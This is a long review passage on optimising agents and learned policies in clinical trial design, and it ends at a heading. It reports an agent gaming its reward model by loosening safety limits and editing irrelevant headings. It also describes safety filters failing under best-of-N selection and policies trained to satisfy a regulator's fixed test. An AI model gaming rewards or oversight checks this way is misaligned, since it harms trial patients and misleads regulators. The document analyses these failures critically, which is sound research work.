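Even a very accurate safety filter can fail if the few unsafe candidates it lets through tend to have the highest scores. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) study systems that discard the candidates a safety model rejects and return the highest-scoring one left. They prove that, under this condition, a large enough search will almost certainly return an unsafe candidate. If the safe candidates tend to score highest, more searching can make the result safer. They saw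 both patterns in tests with language models when they changed only the model that ranked the candidates. They suspect that a search that builds on its own earlier scores would make the problem worse, but they haven't shown it.

ClinicalReTrial looks closer to the bad case, at least for trials that failed to enrol enough people. Its reward for those trials comes from a model trained to distinguish successful trials from ones with poor enrolment. Loosening a safety rule can raise that reward, which includes no separate penalty for harm. Xing and colleagues argue that the system can't exploit the model's quirks by breaking clinical constraints, because every edit must pass the safety judge before it earns a reward.

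The trial of stannsoporfin, the drug for jaundice in newborns, is evidence against this. The highest-scoring of the agent's 11 edits admitted babies taking drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm, with the prescriber's confirmation. Another lowered the minimum birth weight from 2,500 to 1,800 grams. When the sponsor redesigned the trial, it kept both original limits and increased the number of exclusion rules from 4 to 25. The main fix was to enrol only babies whose red blood cells were breaking down for a confirmed reason and who already needed treatment. Two of the agent's edits moved in that direction, but they ranked seventh and last.

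### Success that doesn't help patients

Even a perfect predictor of trial success would be a poor guide to design if success is defined as something other than what patients need. Xing and colleagues say the successes in their training data include trials that finished without major protocol violations or early termination. By that standard, a trial could count as a success without showing that its drug helps anyone.

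An agent can also raise the chance of a positive result by choosing an easier endpoint. Suppose a painkiller reduces pain by half a standard deviation on the first day after surgery and has no effect on the second. With 64 patients per group, a trial that measures pain over the first 24 hours has about 80% power. Over 48 hours, the average effect is half as large, and if scores vary between patients by the same amount, power falls to about 29%. Switching to the 24-hour endpoint nearly triples the probability of success, but the drug still has no effect on the second day. ClinicalReTrial made the same change in one of its replacement endpoints for the dexmedetomidine trial. A shorter endpoint may be right for some drugs, but a rise in predicted success isn't evidence that it is.

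Enrolling healthier patients has a similar effect. Suppose a drug causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients with healthy kidneys and 12% of those with weak kidneys, and each group makes up half of the people with the disease. The expected bleeding rate is 7% in a trial open to everyone but 2% in a trial that excludes patients with weak kidneys, so the second trial looks much safer and is less likely to stop early. If doctors then prescribe the drug to everyone, half of their patients will face a risk that the trial never measured. There are good reasons to exclude frail people, especially from early trials, but excluding them improves the score even without a good reason.

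An edit can also make a trial easier to run but harder to interpret. Hoffmann-La Roche's trial of the anaemia drug Mircera in kidney transplant patients stopped because it enrolled too few people. The protocol required patients to have gone three months without similar drugs, so that any rise in their haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, would be due to Mircera. ClinicalReTrial proposed relaxing this rule and earned a reward of 0.010. The company kept the rule in its successful redesign. A reward based on enrolment increases with the extra patients but doesn't account for the ambiguity of their results.

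### The heart-rhythm drugs in CAST

A surrogate endpoint can mislead even if every measurement is accurate. After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and people who have them frequently are more likely to die suddenly. Drugs could suppress these beats, and doctors hoped that this would save lives. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains the rationale for the trial of the same name (CAST), which tested that idea.

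The researchers randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only after confirming that a drug could suppress their extra heartbeats, so everyone in the comparison had already done well on the surrogate endpoint. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch (1991). Abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

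The researchers stopped giving both drugs and continued with a third, moricizine, in patients at higher risk. They ended that part early too, because too many patients died of cardiac causes in their first two weeks on moricizine and there was little chance of showing a long-term benefit.

An agent rewarded for suppressing extra heartbeats would have rated these drugs highly. A better model of heartbeats wouldn't have corrected this, because the goal was wrong. The agent could also have learned to avoid trials like CAST, because a trial that measures survival takes longer and is more likely to give a disappointing result than one that counts heartbeats. And because CAST stopped early for harm, a database like ClinicalReTrial's would probably list it as a safety failure, even though it gave doctors a reliable reason to stop using dangerous drugs.

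Some surrogate endpoints are reliable, despite the result of CAST. Lowering blood pressure, for example, prevents strokes. But an agent can't learn which surrogates to trust from trials that measured only the surrogate. That requires comparing the surrogate with the outcome that matters to patients, and a surrogate that predicts this outcome for one type of drug may not predict it for another.

### How well the predictor ranks trials

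ClinicalReTrial's predictor would be a weak guide even if trial success were the right goal. Its model for safety failures has a ROC-AUC of 0.656, which means that it ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success about a third of the time, compared with half the time for random guessing.

Xing and colleagues put more emphasis on another measure, PR-AUC, on which the safety model scored 0.925. PR-AUC is the share of trials rated as likely successes that did succeed, averaged over different cut-offs. If most trials in the data were successes, any predictor will get a high value. The full data set contains 9,939 successes and 1,384 safety failures, so 88% of the trials in that comparison succeeded, and random scores would get a PR-AUC of about 0.88.

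| Type of failure | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC | PR-AUC of random scores | Improvement over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | 0.676 | 0.754 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| Safety | 0.656 | 0.925 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| Efficacy | 0.746 | 0.914 | 0.82 | 0.10 |

The safety model has the highest PR-AUC but the smallest improvement over random scores. HINT, the older outcome predictor, also has a high PR-AUC for safety (0.882), although its ROC-AUC of 0.513 is barely better than chance. The table's values for random scores assume that the test trials had the same mix of outcomes as the full data set, and HINT's result suggests that this is about right for safety.

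These models do better than the alternatives that Xing and colleagues tested, and predicting a trial's outcome from its protocol is difficult. But both measures are based on comparing different trials, while the agent has to compare versions of the same trial. Trials differ in drug and disease, so much of a predictor's accuracy can come from the fact that some kinds of drug usually fail, which doesn't help to choose between two dosing schedules for one drug. Xing and colleagues treat a rise of more than 0.03 in predicted success as a sign of a better design, but accuracy in ranking unrelated trials can't establish that the design is better.

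A direct test would need many pairs of protocols for the same drug in which one failed and the other succeeded. The paper has eight such pairs, enough to reveal interesting mistakes but too few to measure accuracy.

### Why a correlation may not survive an edit

The predictor learns which protocol features correlate with success, and the agent then adds or removes those features. But a feature may correlate with success only because both have the same cause, in which case adding it to a protocol does not make the trial more likely to succeed.

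Suppose a data set contains 500 trials by large companies, 80% of which succeeded, and 500 by small ones, 40% of which succeeded. Large companies usually send blood samples to a central laboratory, so 400 of their protocols mention one, compared with 100 of the small companies' protocols. Even if the laboratory makes no difference to success, 72% of the trials whose protocols mention one succeeded, compared with 48% of the others.

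A predictor that isn't given the size of the company will learn to add 24 percentage points when a protocol mentions a central laboratory. Its predictions for ordinary protocols are right on average. But if an agent adds the phrase to a small company's protocol, the predicted probability rises from 48% to 72% while the true probability stays at 40%. More data from the same sources wouldn't help, because the correlation is real. The error appears only when someone edits the text to raise the score, and an agent that tries thousands of edits is likely to find many phrases like this one.

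ClinicalReTrial's predictor seems to respond to text that shouldn't matter. For a trial in patients with narrowed neck arteries, Xing and colleagues hid the lines of the inclusion criteria one at a time and measured how much the prediction changed. The heading "Inclusion Criteria" accounted for 3% of the total effect, and the line requiring written informed consent for 5%. Deleting either line would not change who enters the trial, since patients have to consent anyway. The lines about strokes and similar events, which should matter, had much more influence.

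In a trial of daprodustat, a drug for anaemia in kidney disease, seven of the agent's 13 edits changed headings or introductory lines instead of medical rules. Five of these seven earned a reward of 0.001 or less, and two earned more. Such rewards are small, but the average gain for a whole redesign is only 0.074, so a few of them could make up a noticeable part of that gain.

### Scoring the redesigns again with HINT

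Xing and colleagues recognised that the agent might be exploiting quirks of its reward model. To check, they scored the 60 original protocols and the 60 finished redesigns with HINT, which had not been used in the search.

| Type of failure | Original protocols, reward model | Original protocols, HINT | Gain, reward model | Gain, HINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | 0.506 | 0.539 | 0.103 | 0.106 |
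| Safety | 0.790 | 0.862 | 0.061 | 0.017 |
| Efficacy | 0.820 | 0.334 | 0.058 | 0.081 |
| Overall | 0.705 | 0.578 | 0.074 | 0.068 |

HINT's overall gain was nearly as large as the reward model's, and at least three quarters of the redesigns of each type scored higher than the originals. If the gains were only lucky errors in the reward model, a second model with unrelated errors should have shown almost no gain. The winner's curse from random noise therefore seems to account for only a small part of the enrolment and efficacy results.

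Safety is different. HINT's gain was little more than a quarter of the reward model's. Xing and colleagues suggest that HINT had less room to raise these scores because it already rated the original protocols highly, and that editing a protocol can't do much about a toxic drug. The lack of room explains only part of the difference, because HINT's gain closed 12% of the gap between the original score and certainty, while the reward model's closed 29%. In any case, HINT ranks safety failures so poorly that its scores for these 20 redesigns are weak evidence, whether or not they agree with the reward model's.

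Xing and colleagues describe the result as "directional corroboration rather than absolute confirmation", which is fair. They also point out that both models use eligibility text, drug molecules and disease codes as input. Both also learned from past trials, so they can share misleading correlations. In the central laboratory example, a second predictor without data on the company's size would also give the design a higher score for the added phrase.

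In the efficacy results, HINT gave the original protocols an average success probability of 33%, while the reward model gave them 82%. Despite this gap, both models gave higher scores after the edits. The edits may be good, or both models may be responding to the same wording. Scoring the protocols again can't show which is true, because neither score comes from a trial that used the edits.

### Simulated patients who differ from real ones

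A simulator avoids some of these problems because it estimates what a design would do instead of scoring how closely the text resembles earlier protocols. But the estimate depends on how realistic the simulated patients are. Matsuura and colleagues found the weakness in two of their phase II rules by testing them on a kind of curve that was missing from training. If the simulated patients used for testing have the same fault as those used for training, a policy can pass every test and still fail in practice.

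*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) shows how this can happen. The paper studies policies for adjusting insulin doses, not for designing trials, but its experiment is relevant to any agent that learns from preprocessed patient data. Hospital staff measure and treat patients at irregular times, and researchers usually apply temporal resampling, which means sorting the records into equal time intervals and averaging the values in each one. Of the 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 used resampled data, and 45 tested their policies only on past records.

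Averaging can hide dangerous events. If a patient's blood glucose is 2.8, 6.0, 8.0 and 9.0 mmol/L over four hours, the average is a healthy 6.45, although the first reading is dangerously low. Resampling can also reverse the apparent order of cause and effect. Suppose a patient's glucose rises sharply and a nurse increases the insulin 14 minutes later. To avoid using information from the future, researchers usually pair each interval's treatment with measurements from the interval before. If the high reading and the nurse's response fall in the same interval, the resampled record shows the insulin increase before the high glucose. An agent could learn that more insulin is followed by high glucose.

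Frost and colleagues looked for these distortions in the records of 12,238 intensive care patients. When a high or low glucose reading led to a change in insulin, resampling reversed the order of the two events more than 70% of the time even with one-hour intervals, and more often with longer ones.

To measure the effect on performance, Frost and colleagues used a diabetes simulator that the FDA accepts in place of some animal studies. They divided 30 virtual patients into 18 for training, 6 for validation and 6 for the final test. To generate a large set of records, they had a reasonably good policy adjust insulin, in place of a doctor, at random intervals of between ten minutes and two hours. They then trained three kinds of learning algorithm on four versions of these records: the originals, a version divided into ten-minute steps, and versions averaged over two and four hours. They repeated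 each training run 50 times and tested the resulting policies on the virtual patients, with decisions at both regular and irregular times.

Policies trained on the original records did best. Those trained on four-hour averages did up to 60% worse. They all also did worse than the policy that had generated the data, so a doctor who switched to one of them would have made the patients' glucose control worse.

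The standard test on past records didn't detect the problem. For policies trained on two-hour or four-hour averages, it predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved, because the test records had the same distortions as the training data. On the original records, it was reasonably accurate for the two algorithms that try to improve on past decisions. A developer who resampled the data and then ran a careful retrospective test would therefore have had seemingly strong evidence that a bad policy worked well.

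The size of the effect may be different in hospitals, because the simulator spaced decisions randomly, whereas real staff act sooner when a patient gets worse. Frost and colleagues also note that their simplified simulator may make policies more sensitive to lost information. But simulators for trial design simplify timing too. Yuan's dose-finding simulations, for example, have no delayed toxicities, so more tests in the same simulator can't show how well the policy would work when a toxicity is delayed.

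### Priors that are confidently wrong

Simulations can also misrepresent patients when the designers are wrong about the treatments. In the Princeton undergraduate thesis *Bayesian Adaptive Clinical Trials*, Willer (2025) trained an agent to divide patients among treatments as results came in. The agent's state included the outcomes so far and an estimated success rate for each treatment, updated from a prior belief as data arrived. The reward included a term for information gained between decisions, to encourage the agent to try uncertain treatments.

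Willer trained the agent in two ways. When the simulated patients' outcomes followed the treatments' true success rates, the agent came close to the results of an ideal policy that knew those rates, in scenarios with different cohort sizes and trial lengths. In the second method, the outcomes followed the agent's own estimates, which is closer to real trial design because designers don't know the true rates. Performance fell when uncertainty was high or the prior was poor, and the results sometimes favoured a fixed allocation over an adaptive one.

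Suppose, for example, that treatment A helps 60% of patients and treatment B helps 70%. The designers estimate A correctly but think B helps only 40%, and they are as confident in this as if they had seen it in 20 patients. If the simulated outcomes follow these estimates, B does badly in training, and the agent learns that giving it to patients is usually a waste. In the real trial, about 40 patients with typical results would have to receive B before its estimated success rate reached A's. An agent that has learned to favour A may never give B to that many patients.

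Using a prior is still reasonable when there is good evidence for it. Ignoring that evidence would also be a mistake in a trial with few patients, because its own results provide limited information. In simulations from *Data-driven Design of Randomized Control Trials with Guaranteed Treatment Effects* (2024), designs that used an informative prior did up to 18% better than a leading adaptive method that used none, and 23% better on data from a real-world source. They still did better than a simpler two-stage design when the prior was slightly wrong.

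The danger is greatest when the prior is confident but wrong for a particular group. *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* (2026) discusses the cancer drug 5-FU, which some people break down slowly because they have too little of an enzyme called DPD. A model of the average patient that leaves out DPD will be wrong for these patients, however well it fits everyone else. The paper gives a formula for the minimum extra experimentation needed to overcome a wrong prior. Designers can calculate this before the trial starts, but only if they consider that the prior might be wrong.

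Designers can also train a policy on patients who differ from their best guess. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for treatment schedules in advanced prostate cancer, allowing for errors in measuring a blood marker and for changes in how the disease develops. In a simulator fitted to clinical data, the policy did better than an existing method across a wide range of scenarios, and it lost almost no performance when the original assumptions were right. This is encouraging, but the researchers chose the scenarios, and a real disease may change in a way that none of them included.

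## Keeping the statistical test valid

A poor simulator can lead an agent to a wasteful design, but a valid final test still limits how often an ineffective treatment passes, because it compares real patients. An agent that edits the protocol before the trial doesn't weaken this protection, even if it tries thousands of drafts, because it never sees the outcomes that the test will analyse. A rule that acts during the trial can weaken the protection badly, because it responds to early results that are counted again in the final analysis. The usual calculations assume that early results don't affect how the trial is run.

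### How early results raise the error rate

In the earlier example, the existing treatment helps 20% of patients, and a new one passes if at least 8 of 20 patients respond. A new treatment that is no better passes 3.2% of the time. Suppose the researchers also check the results after the first 10 patients and stop with a positive result if at least 5 have responded. That rule alone would pass a treatment that is no better 3.3% of the time, and the two rules together would pass it 5.2% of the time.

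Confirmatory trials often accept a 2.5% chance that a drug with no effect will appear to work. Testing the accumulating data at five equally spaced points, using the 2.5% threshold each time, raises that chance to about 7%, and testing at ten points raises it to nearly 10%.

Changing the sample size can also raise the false-positive rate, even if there is only one final test. Suppose a rule ends the trial at once if the early results already pass. If they fall just short, it adds a few patients, so that a little luck is enough to pass. If they are poor, it adds many patients, so that the new data outweigh the old. The most aggressive version of this rule raises the false-positive rate from 2.5% to 6.2%. An agent rewarded for positive results could learn the rule without being programmed to use it, because the rule also makes effective drugs more likely to pass.

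FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) warns that adjusting the sample size to the estimated effect can more than double the type I error rate if the analysis ignores the adjustment. It is a draft guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common standards for drug regulators.

Response-adaptive allocation can also bias the comparison if patients who enrol late differ from those who enrol early. Suppose the drug has no effect, but the first 100 patients score 10 on average and the next 100 score 11 because general care has improved. The allocation rule splits the first 100 equally but gives the drug to 80 of the second 100. The drug group then averages 10.6 and the comparison group 10.3, only because a larger share of the drug group enrolled late.

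### Lowering the threshold by simulation

One remedy is to measure the error rate in simulation and tighten the test until the rate is acceptable. Matsuura and colleagues did this for their four phase II allocation rules. They simulated trials of a drug with no benefit at any dose and recorded each trial's p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as favourable if the drug does nothing. A trial normally counts as positive if its p-value is below 0.025. They lowered that threshold for each rule until about 2.5% of the simulated trials were positive.

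| Reward used in training | Threshold after adjustment |
|---|---|
| Curve type | 0.024 |
| Power | 0.0235 |
| Target dose | 0.021 |
| Curve error | 0.0165 |

The rule trained on curve error, which the researchers recommend for general use, needed the largest cut in the significance threshold, from 0.025 to 0.0165. The same cut would lower a conventional trial's power from 90% to about 87%. The thresholds differed even though all four rules came from the same simulator and varied only in their rewards, so a team that retrained its network would have to calibrate the test again.

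Random error in the simulations is the smaller worry. With 10,000 simulated trials, chance can move an estimated error rate of 2.5% by about 0.3 percentage points either way, which is at least as large as the two smallest adjustments in the table. Simulating a million trials would reduce that to 0.03 points and take little computing time.

A bigger problem is that Matsuura and colleagues calibrated each threshold on a single scenario, in which no dose has any effect and patients' outcomes follow a bell curve with a variance of 4.5. If real outcomes vary more, or a few patients have extreme results, the network will receive inputs unlike those in the simulations and may allocate patients differently. The error rate could then exceed 2.5%. Designers can simulate more scenarios and use the strictest threshold, but the worst case may lie between the ones they tried. The calibration also assumes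 that the trial always follows the network, so it doesn't cover trials in which doctors overrule it. Matsuura and colleagues call for a test with a theoretical guarantee.

### A test that holds under any interim rule

For trials that adapt at planned interim analyses, such a test has existed since 1994, when Peter Bauer and Kornelia Köhne published *Evaluation of experiments with adaptive interim analyses*. Their combination test divides the trial into two stages with different patients. Statisticians calculate one p-value, p₁, from the first-stage patients alone and another, p₂, from the second-stage patients alone. The trial succeeds if

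p₁ × p₂ ≤ c, where c(1 − ln c) = α

Here α is the permitted type I error and ln is the natural logarithm. For an α of 2.5%, c is about 0.0038. If the two stages give p-values of 0.10 and 0.03, their product is 0.003 and the trial passes, although neither stage would pass alone.

The test works because the second stage uses new patients. If the drug has no effect, p₁ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. So is p₂, whatever design the interim rule picks for the second stage, because chance variation in the new patients' results doesn't depend on what happened before. The product of p₁ and p₂ is then below 0.0038 in 2.5% of trials. The interim rule can be a neural network, a committee vote or someone's intuition, and doctors can overrule it without affecting this false positive rate. The test also removes the problem of late enrolment if the allocation is random and its ratio stays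 fixed within each stage, because each p-value then compares patients from the same period.

A common variant converts each stage's result into a z-score, the observed difference divided by its standard error, and combines the scores as

Z = (Z₁ + Z₂) / √2

At an α of 2.5%, the trial passes if Z is at least 1.96. The two versions sometimes give different results. P-values of 0.10 and 0.05 fail the product test because their product, 0.005, is above 0.0038, but they give a Z of 2.07 and pass the variant. The designers must therefore choose a version before the trial starts.

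The stages also have to stay separate. Suppose the interim rule uses early tumour scans from 30 patients whose survival will count towards the second stage. The size of that stage could then depend on data that partly predict its result, and the guarantee would fail. This mistake is easy to make with machine learning, because developers tend to give a network every measurement they have.

Keeping this guarantee can waste some data. If the first stage has 50 patients and the second has 200, weighting the stages equally gives each second-stage patient less influence than each first-stage patient. The combined result from all 250 patients is then about as informative as a conventional trial of 225. To choose better weights, designers have to guess the stage sizes beforehand.

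### Training a policy against a regulator's test

A designer who knows which test the regulator will apply can train an interim policy to do well under it. Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, tried this on a simulated two-stage trial, a problem that Ondra and colleagues devised and solved exactly in 2019. The drug might help all patients or only the half who have a certain biomarker, a measurable biological trait. After the first stage, the policy can stop the trial, continue only with patients who have the biomarker, or continue with everyone. It also chooses how many patients to add.

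The regulator tests two claims, that the drug works in patients with the biomarker and that it works on average in everyone. Both are tested with the Z variant of the combination test, and the chance of any false claim must stay within 2.5%. A Bonferroni test ensures this by testing each claim at the 1.25% level. A Simes test is less strict when both results are good. For instance, in a single-stage trial with p-values of 0.020 and 0.024, both claims would fail the Bonferroni test but pass the Simes test. Approval for everyone also requires some sign of benefit in each half of the population.

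The reward is the value of any approval minus the cost of the trial. Approval for everyone is worth €1 billion × (the drug's true effect − 0.1), with the effect measured in standard deviations. Approving a useless drug for everyone therefore costs €100 million. Each patient costs €50,000 plus screening. Iqbal and Rainforth assumed a 20% chance that the drug does nothing, a 20% chance that it helps only patients with the biomarker, and a 60% chance that it helps patients with and without the biomarker.

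They used a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units. Its inputs were the first-stage results, the first-stage sample sizes and the current probability of each hypothesis about the drug. Training used up to 131 million simulated trials and took less than half a minute on an ordinary processor. The researchers then simulated 400,000 trials for each of 100 possible first stages and picked the best first stage. The table gives the average value per trial in millions of euros.

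| Design | Under the Bonferroni test | Under the Simes test |
|---|---|---|
| Best single-stage design for each test | 52.27 | 53.29 |
| Policy trained for Bonferroni | 57.79 | 57.57 |
| Policy trained for Simes | 57.59 | 57.76 |
| Exact solution for Bonferroni | 57.97 | 57.63 |

Under the Bonferroni test, the learned policy reached 99.7% of the exact solution's value and beat the best single-stage design by just over 10%. Most of that gain comes from adaptation itself, since the exact solution does slightly better without a network. The exact method took 54 minutes, while training the policy and choosing the first stage took under four. The exact method also needs a formula for the probability of passing, which exists for the Bonferroni test. Training the network only requires running the test on simulated data, so Iqbal and Rainforth could use the Simes test as well. Training for the wrong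 one of these two tests reduced the policy's performance very little.

The researchers also looked for the best single-stage design on the assumption that the regulator shared the designer's beliefs and goals. The best choice was to run no trial, because on those beliefs approving the drug immediately was worth €87.5 million, while the best trial was worth €75.5 million after costs. A real regulator doesn't approve a drug without a trial, so this design is worth nothing under either test.

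The values in the table depend on the researchers' beliefs about the drug, because the same beliefs generated the training trials and the test trials. If those beliefs are wrong, the policy may stop good trials or enrol far too many patients. But the limit on false claims still holds, because the combination test doesn't use those beliefs. A conventional dose-finding simulation doesn't give a comparable assurance.

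### Randomising first and adapting later

A simpler approach is to keep the algorithm away from the patients whose results are used in the test. In the two-stage design by Klein and colleagues, the first stage is an ordinary randomised trial, and the test uses only its results. In the second stage, a model searches the waiting patients, ten at a time, for those whose outcomes would be most informative. In one version, it selects the patients for whom its prediction of the better treatment is least certain, then gives each the treatment it currently predicts is better. The final rule about who should get the drug uses data from all the patients.

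A combination test couldn't simply add the second-stage patients, because when the algorithm chooses their treatments, there is no randomised comparison to test. Some versions of the design randomise treatment in the second stage, but the patients are still specially selected. If a drug helps a few people and harms the rest, a trial that mostly enrols those few could find a benefit that the average patient won't get.

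Separation reduces power because the test uses fewer patients. A trial with 90% power would have about 63% if only half of its patients counted towards the test. The warfarin simulation did not show this loss of power, even though the test used only 200 of the 400 patients, because the effect was large enough that every trial passed. Two other simulations did show it, one using artificial data and the other using Brazilian records of people in hospital with COVID-19. The researchers removed some treated patients who had died from the Brazilian data so that the treatment would look beneficial. The benefit scores are the post-trial objectives that Klein and colleagues defined, on a different scale for each data set.

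| Data | Design | Trials that passed | Average benefit | Benefit in worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 100 patients | Conventional trial | 20 of 20 | 3.07 | 0.36 |
| Artificial, 100 patients | First half randomised | 17 of 20 | 2.84 | 1.21 |
| Artificial, 100 patients | Switch after a positive result | 19 of 20 | 3.07 | 1.23 |
| COVID-19, 400 patients | Conventional trial | 8 of 8 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
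| COVID-19, 400 patients | First half randomised | 7 of 8 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

In both simulations, the worst-off group did better under the two-stage design. But nobody gets the new treatment when the test fails, and this pulled the average benefit below that of the conventional trial. In a third simulation, with 300 patients, a two-stage design with only 70 patients in the first stage also passed the test less often and had a lower average benefit than a conventional trial. The pass rates are rough because there were so few runs, but the difference is in the direction that theory predicts.

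Switching to the algorithm only after a positive result recovers most of the lost power. Patients are randomised until the trial passes its statistical test, and the algorithm assigns treatment after that. Testing the data repeatedly raises the risk of a false positive, so Klein and colleagues use a standard schedule that allows very little of that risk early on. Out of a total of 5%, the cumulative risk allowed is less than 0.01% by the time a quarter of the patients have results, 0.6% by halfway and 2.4% by three quarters. If the drug's effect is modest, the trial may never switch, in which case it is a conventional trial with slightly stricter thresholds.

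The test supports only the claim that the drug works on average. The rule for who should receive it is estimated separately, and the trial does not test that rule. Gazi and colleagues likewise treat learning during a deployment and statistical inference afterwards as separate tasks. Klein and colleagues advise against their design when outcomes take a long time to observe or patients probably respond alike, which rules out many trials.

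### Designing for someone else's decision

More data would seem to be better for everyone. That is true on average for people who will make the decision themselves, because they can adjust their choice to whatever they learn. Iqbal and Rainforth prove that it can be false for a designer when someone else applies a fixed rule. Let b be the designer's belief about the drug and r(b) the designer's expected loss if the rule acts at that belief. More informative data never hurts on average if and only if

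r(λb₁ + (1 − λ)b₂) ≥ λr(b₁) + (1 − λ)r(b₂)

for all beliefs b₁ and b₂ and every λ between 0 and 1. In other words, the loss at an intermediate belief must be at least as large as the average loss at the firmer beliefs to which more evidence might lead. Choosing the best action at every belief guarantees this. A fixed rule may not, because stronger evidence can push it into a worse decision.

The theorem covers rules that depend on the data only through the designer's beliefs, but a plain significance test has the same weakness. Suppose a drug is equally likely to have an effect of 0.3 or 0.05 standard deviations. Approval is worth €200 million in the first case and minus €50 million in the second, because so small a benefit doesn't justify the drug's cost. With 200 patients per group, the drug passes a 2.5% test 85% of the time if the effect is large and 7% if it is small, for an average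 value of about €83 million. With 10,000 per group, it almost always passes if the effect is large, but it also passes 94% of the time if the effect is small. The larger trial shows that the effect is tiny, but the drug still passes because the test checks only whether it has any effect. The average value therefore falls to €76 million, even if the extra patients cost nothing.

The designer here wants to benefit the public, but a sponsor may prefer weak evidence because it can make approval more likely. Suppose a regulator approves any drug that is at least 80% likely to work, and everyone initially believes a drug has a 40% chance of working. A trial that always revealed the truth would lead to approval 40% of the time. A weaker trial might pass every effective drug and one in six ineffective ones. It would lead to approval 50% of the time, since 0.4 + 0.6/6 = 0.5, and a drug that passed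 would be exactly 80% likely to work. All of the additional approvals would go to ineffective drugs. A 2.5% limit on type I error would rule out this trial, which has a type I error rate of about 17%.

An agent could find such designs without anyone intending it, if its reward counted approvals and its simulator included the regulator's rule. Iqbal and Rainforth trained a policy on a similar problem, in which a manufacturer inspects a batch of goods to persuade a sceptical buyer who suspects four of the batch's 16 zones. The policy sent 96% of its first five inspections to those four zones, while a policy trained on the manufacturer's own beliefs sent 15%. The second policy stopped once the manufacturer would have been satisfied, and the buyer accepted fewer than 1% of its batches. Collecting the evidence a sceptic wants is often good practice, as when a sponsor measures what worries a regulator,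 but the method is equally good at finding evidence that does little more than satisfy the regulator's rule.

Iqbal and Rainforth show that a decision maker, such as a regulator, can expect to do at least as well with a trial as without one if they see all the data, understand how it arose and take the action they judge best. Withholding results or following a rigid rule removes that assurance. Even a flexible regulator may do worse than they would have with a different trial that the sponsor chose not to run. A sponsor who trains a policy against a regulator's test should therefore disclose the reward, commit to releasing all the results, and show how the chosen design compares with alternatives that would give the regulator more information.

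### What a valid test leaves open

A statistical test can be valid even if its result is of little use to patients. Encainide and flecainide suppressed extra heartbeats but also killed people. A trial with heartbeat suppression as its endpoint would have correctly reported a positive result for both drugs.

The choice of comparator can mislead in the same way. Suppose a new drug and the proper dose of an existing treatment each help 50% of patients, while a low dose of the existing treatment helps only 35%. With 200 patients per group, a trial has a 2.5% chance of declaring the new drug better than the proper dose, but about an 86% chance of declaring it better than the low dose. Declaring it better than the low dose would not be a type I error, because it is better. An agent free to edit the comparator could therefore raise its score this way and still pass every statistical check.

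A valid test also doesn't ensure an accurate estimate of the benefit. In the earlier example, a trial stops after 10 patients if at least 5 respond. If the treatment truly helps 40% of patients, the trials that stop early will report an average response rate of 56%, because trials with fewer responses continue. FDA's draft text recommends estimates that account for the adaptation. It also notes that some adaptive trials provide less information about safety. A trial that stops early for benefit has fewer patients in whom a rare side effect could appear.

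### Draft guidance on adaptive and Bayesian trials

The E20 guideline, which applies mainly to confirmatory trials, asks sponsors to limit the number and complexity of adaptations and to justify each one. It also asks them to compare the design with alternatives, including non-adaptive ones, on measures such as power and expected sample size. An adaptive confirmatory trial generally shouldn't replace a proper study of different doses.

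Two of its recommendations apply directly to learned rules. The protocol should clearly describe the rule for each adaptation, and the independent committee monitoring the trial should understand and support it. A frozen network is a precise rule, but it is hard to understand. Matsuura and colleagues acknowledge this about their own network and suggest that the protocol state the inputs, actions and reward and include worked examples.

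The draft also generally recommends tests that remain valid if the trial departs from its planned rule. In its example, a trial is due to continue with whichever of two doses works better, but the interim data reveal an unexpected safety problem at the higher dose. The people running the trial should be free to choose the lower dose. A combination test allows this but a threshold calibrated to a network's exact behaviour does not, which is a strong reason to prefer the combination test for a learned rule in a confirmatory trial.

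In *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, Eglovitch (2026) reports drug companies' complaints that adaptive designs would need more justification than conventional ones. Requiring more justification is reasonable when the adaptation rule is a neural network, but harder to defend when the trial has a single planned interim analysis. The European Medicines Agency's *Overview of comments received on ICH E20 Guideline* includes a request for explicit recognition of more advanced adaptive methods.

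ICH endorsed the draft E20 guideline for consultation in June 2025, and the FDA published it that September with the label "Not for implementation". Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*, on the June 2026 assembly, lists only one final guideline, an annex on good clinical practice. It is unclear whether ICH finalised E20 when it met again in November. RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon* reports the adoption of a different guideline after that meeting.

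E20 applies its principles to Bayesian trials too, and EMA's *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials* invites further examples of Bayesian methods. The FDA's January 2026 draft on Bayesian trials is more flexible because it lets a sponsor and the agency agree on a measure other than type I error.

That flexibility could help in rare diseases, where meeting a conventional error rate may require more patients than exist, but repeated looks still increase the chance that a useless drug passes. With a neutral prior, requiring a 97.5% probability that a drug works is the same as requiring a p-value below 2.5% in a simple trial, so five looks would let a useless drug pass about 7% of the time. An optimistic prior would raise that rate further. A sponsor who proposes a learned rule with a Bayesian criterion should report how often useless drugs would pass, even if the agency has agreed to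 judge the trial by a different measure.

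## What optimisation can do to the people enrolled

A limit on false positives protects future patients from useless drugs, but it does little for the people in the trial. They accept risks mainly to benefit others, and asking them to do so is fair only if there is equipoise and informed consent. Equipoise means real doubt about which treatment is better. Informed consent means each participant agrees freely after learning what the trial involves and what it could do to them.

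### Equipoise and consent when an algorithm chooses

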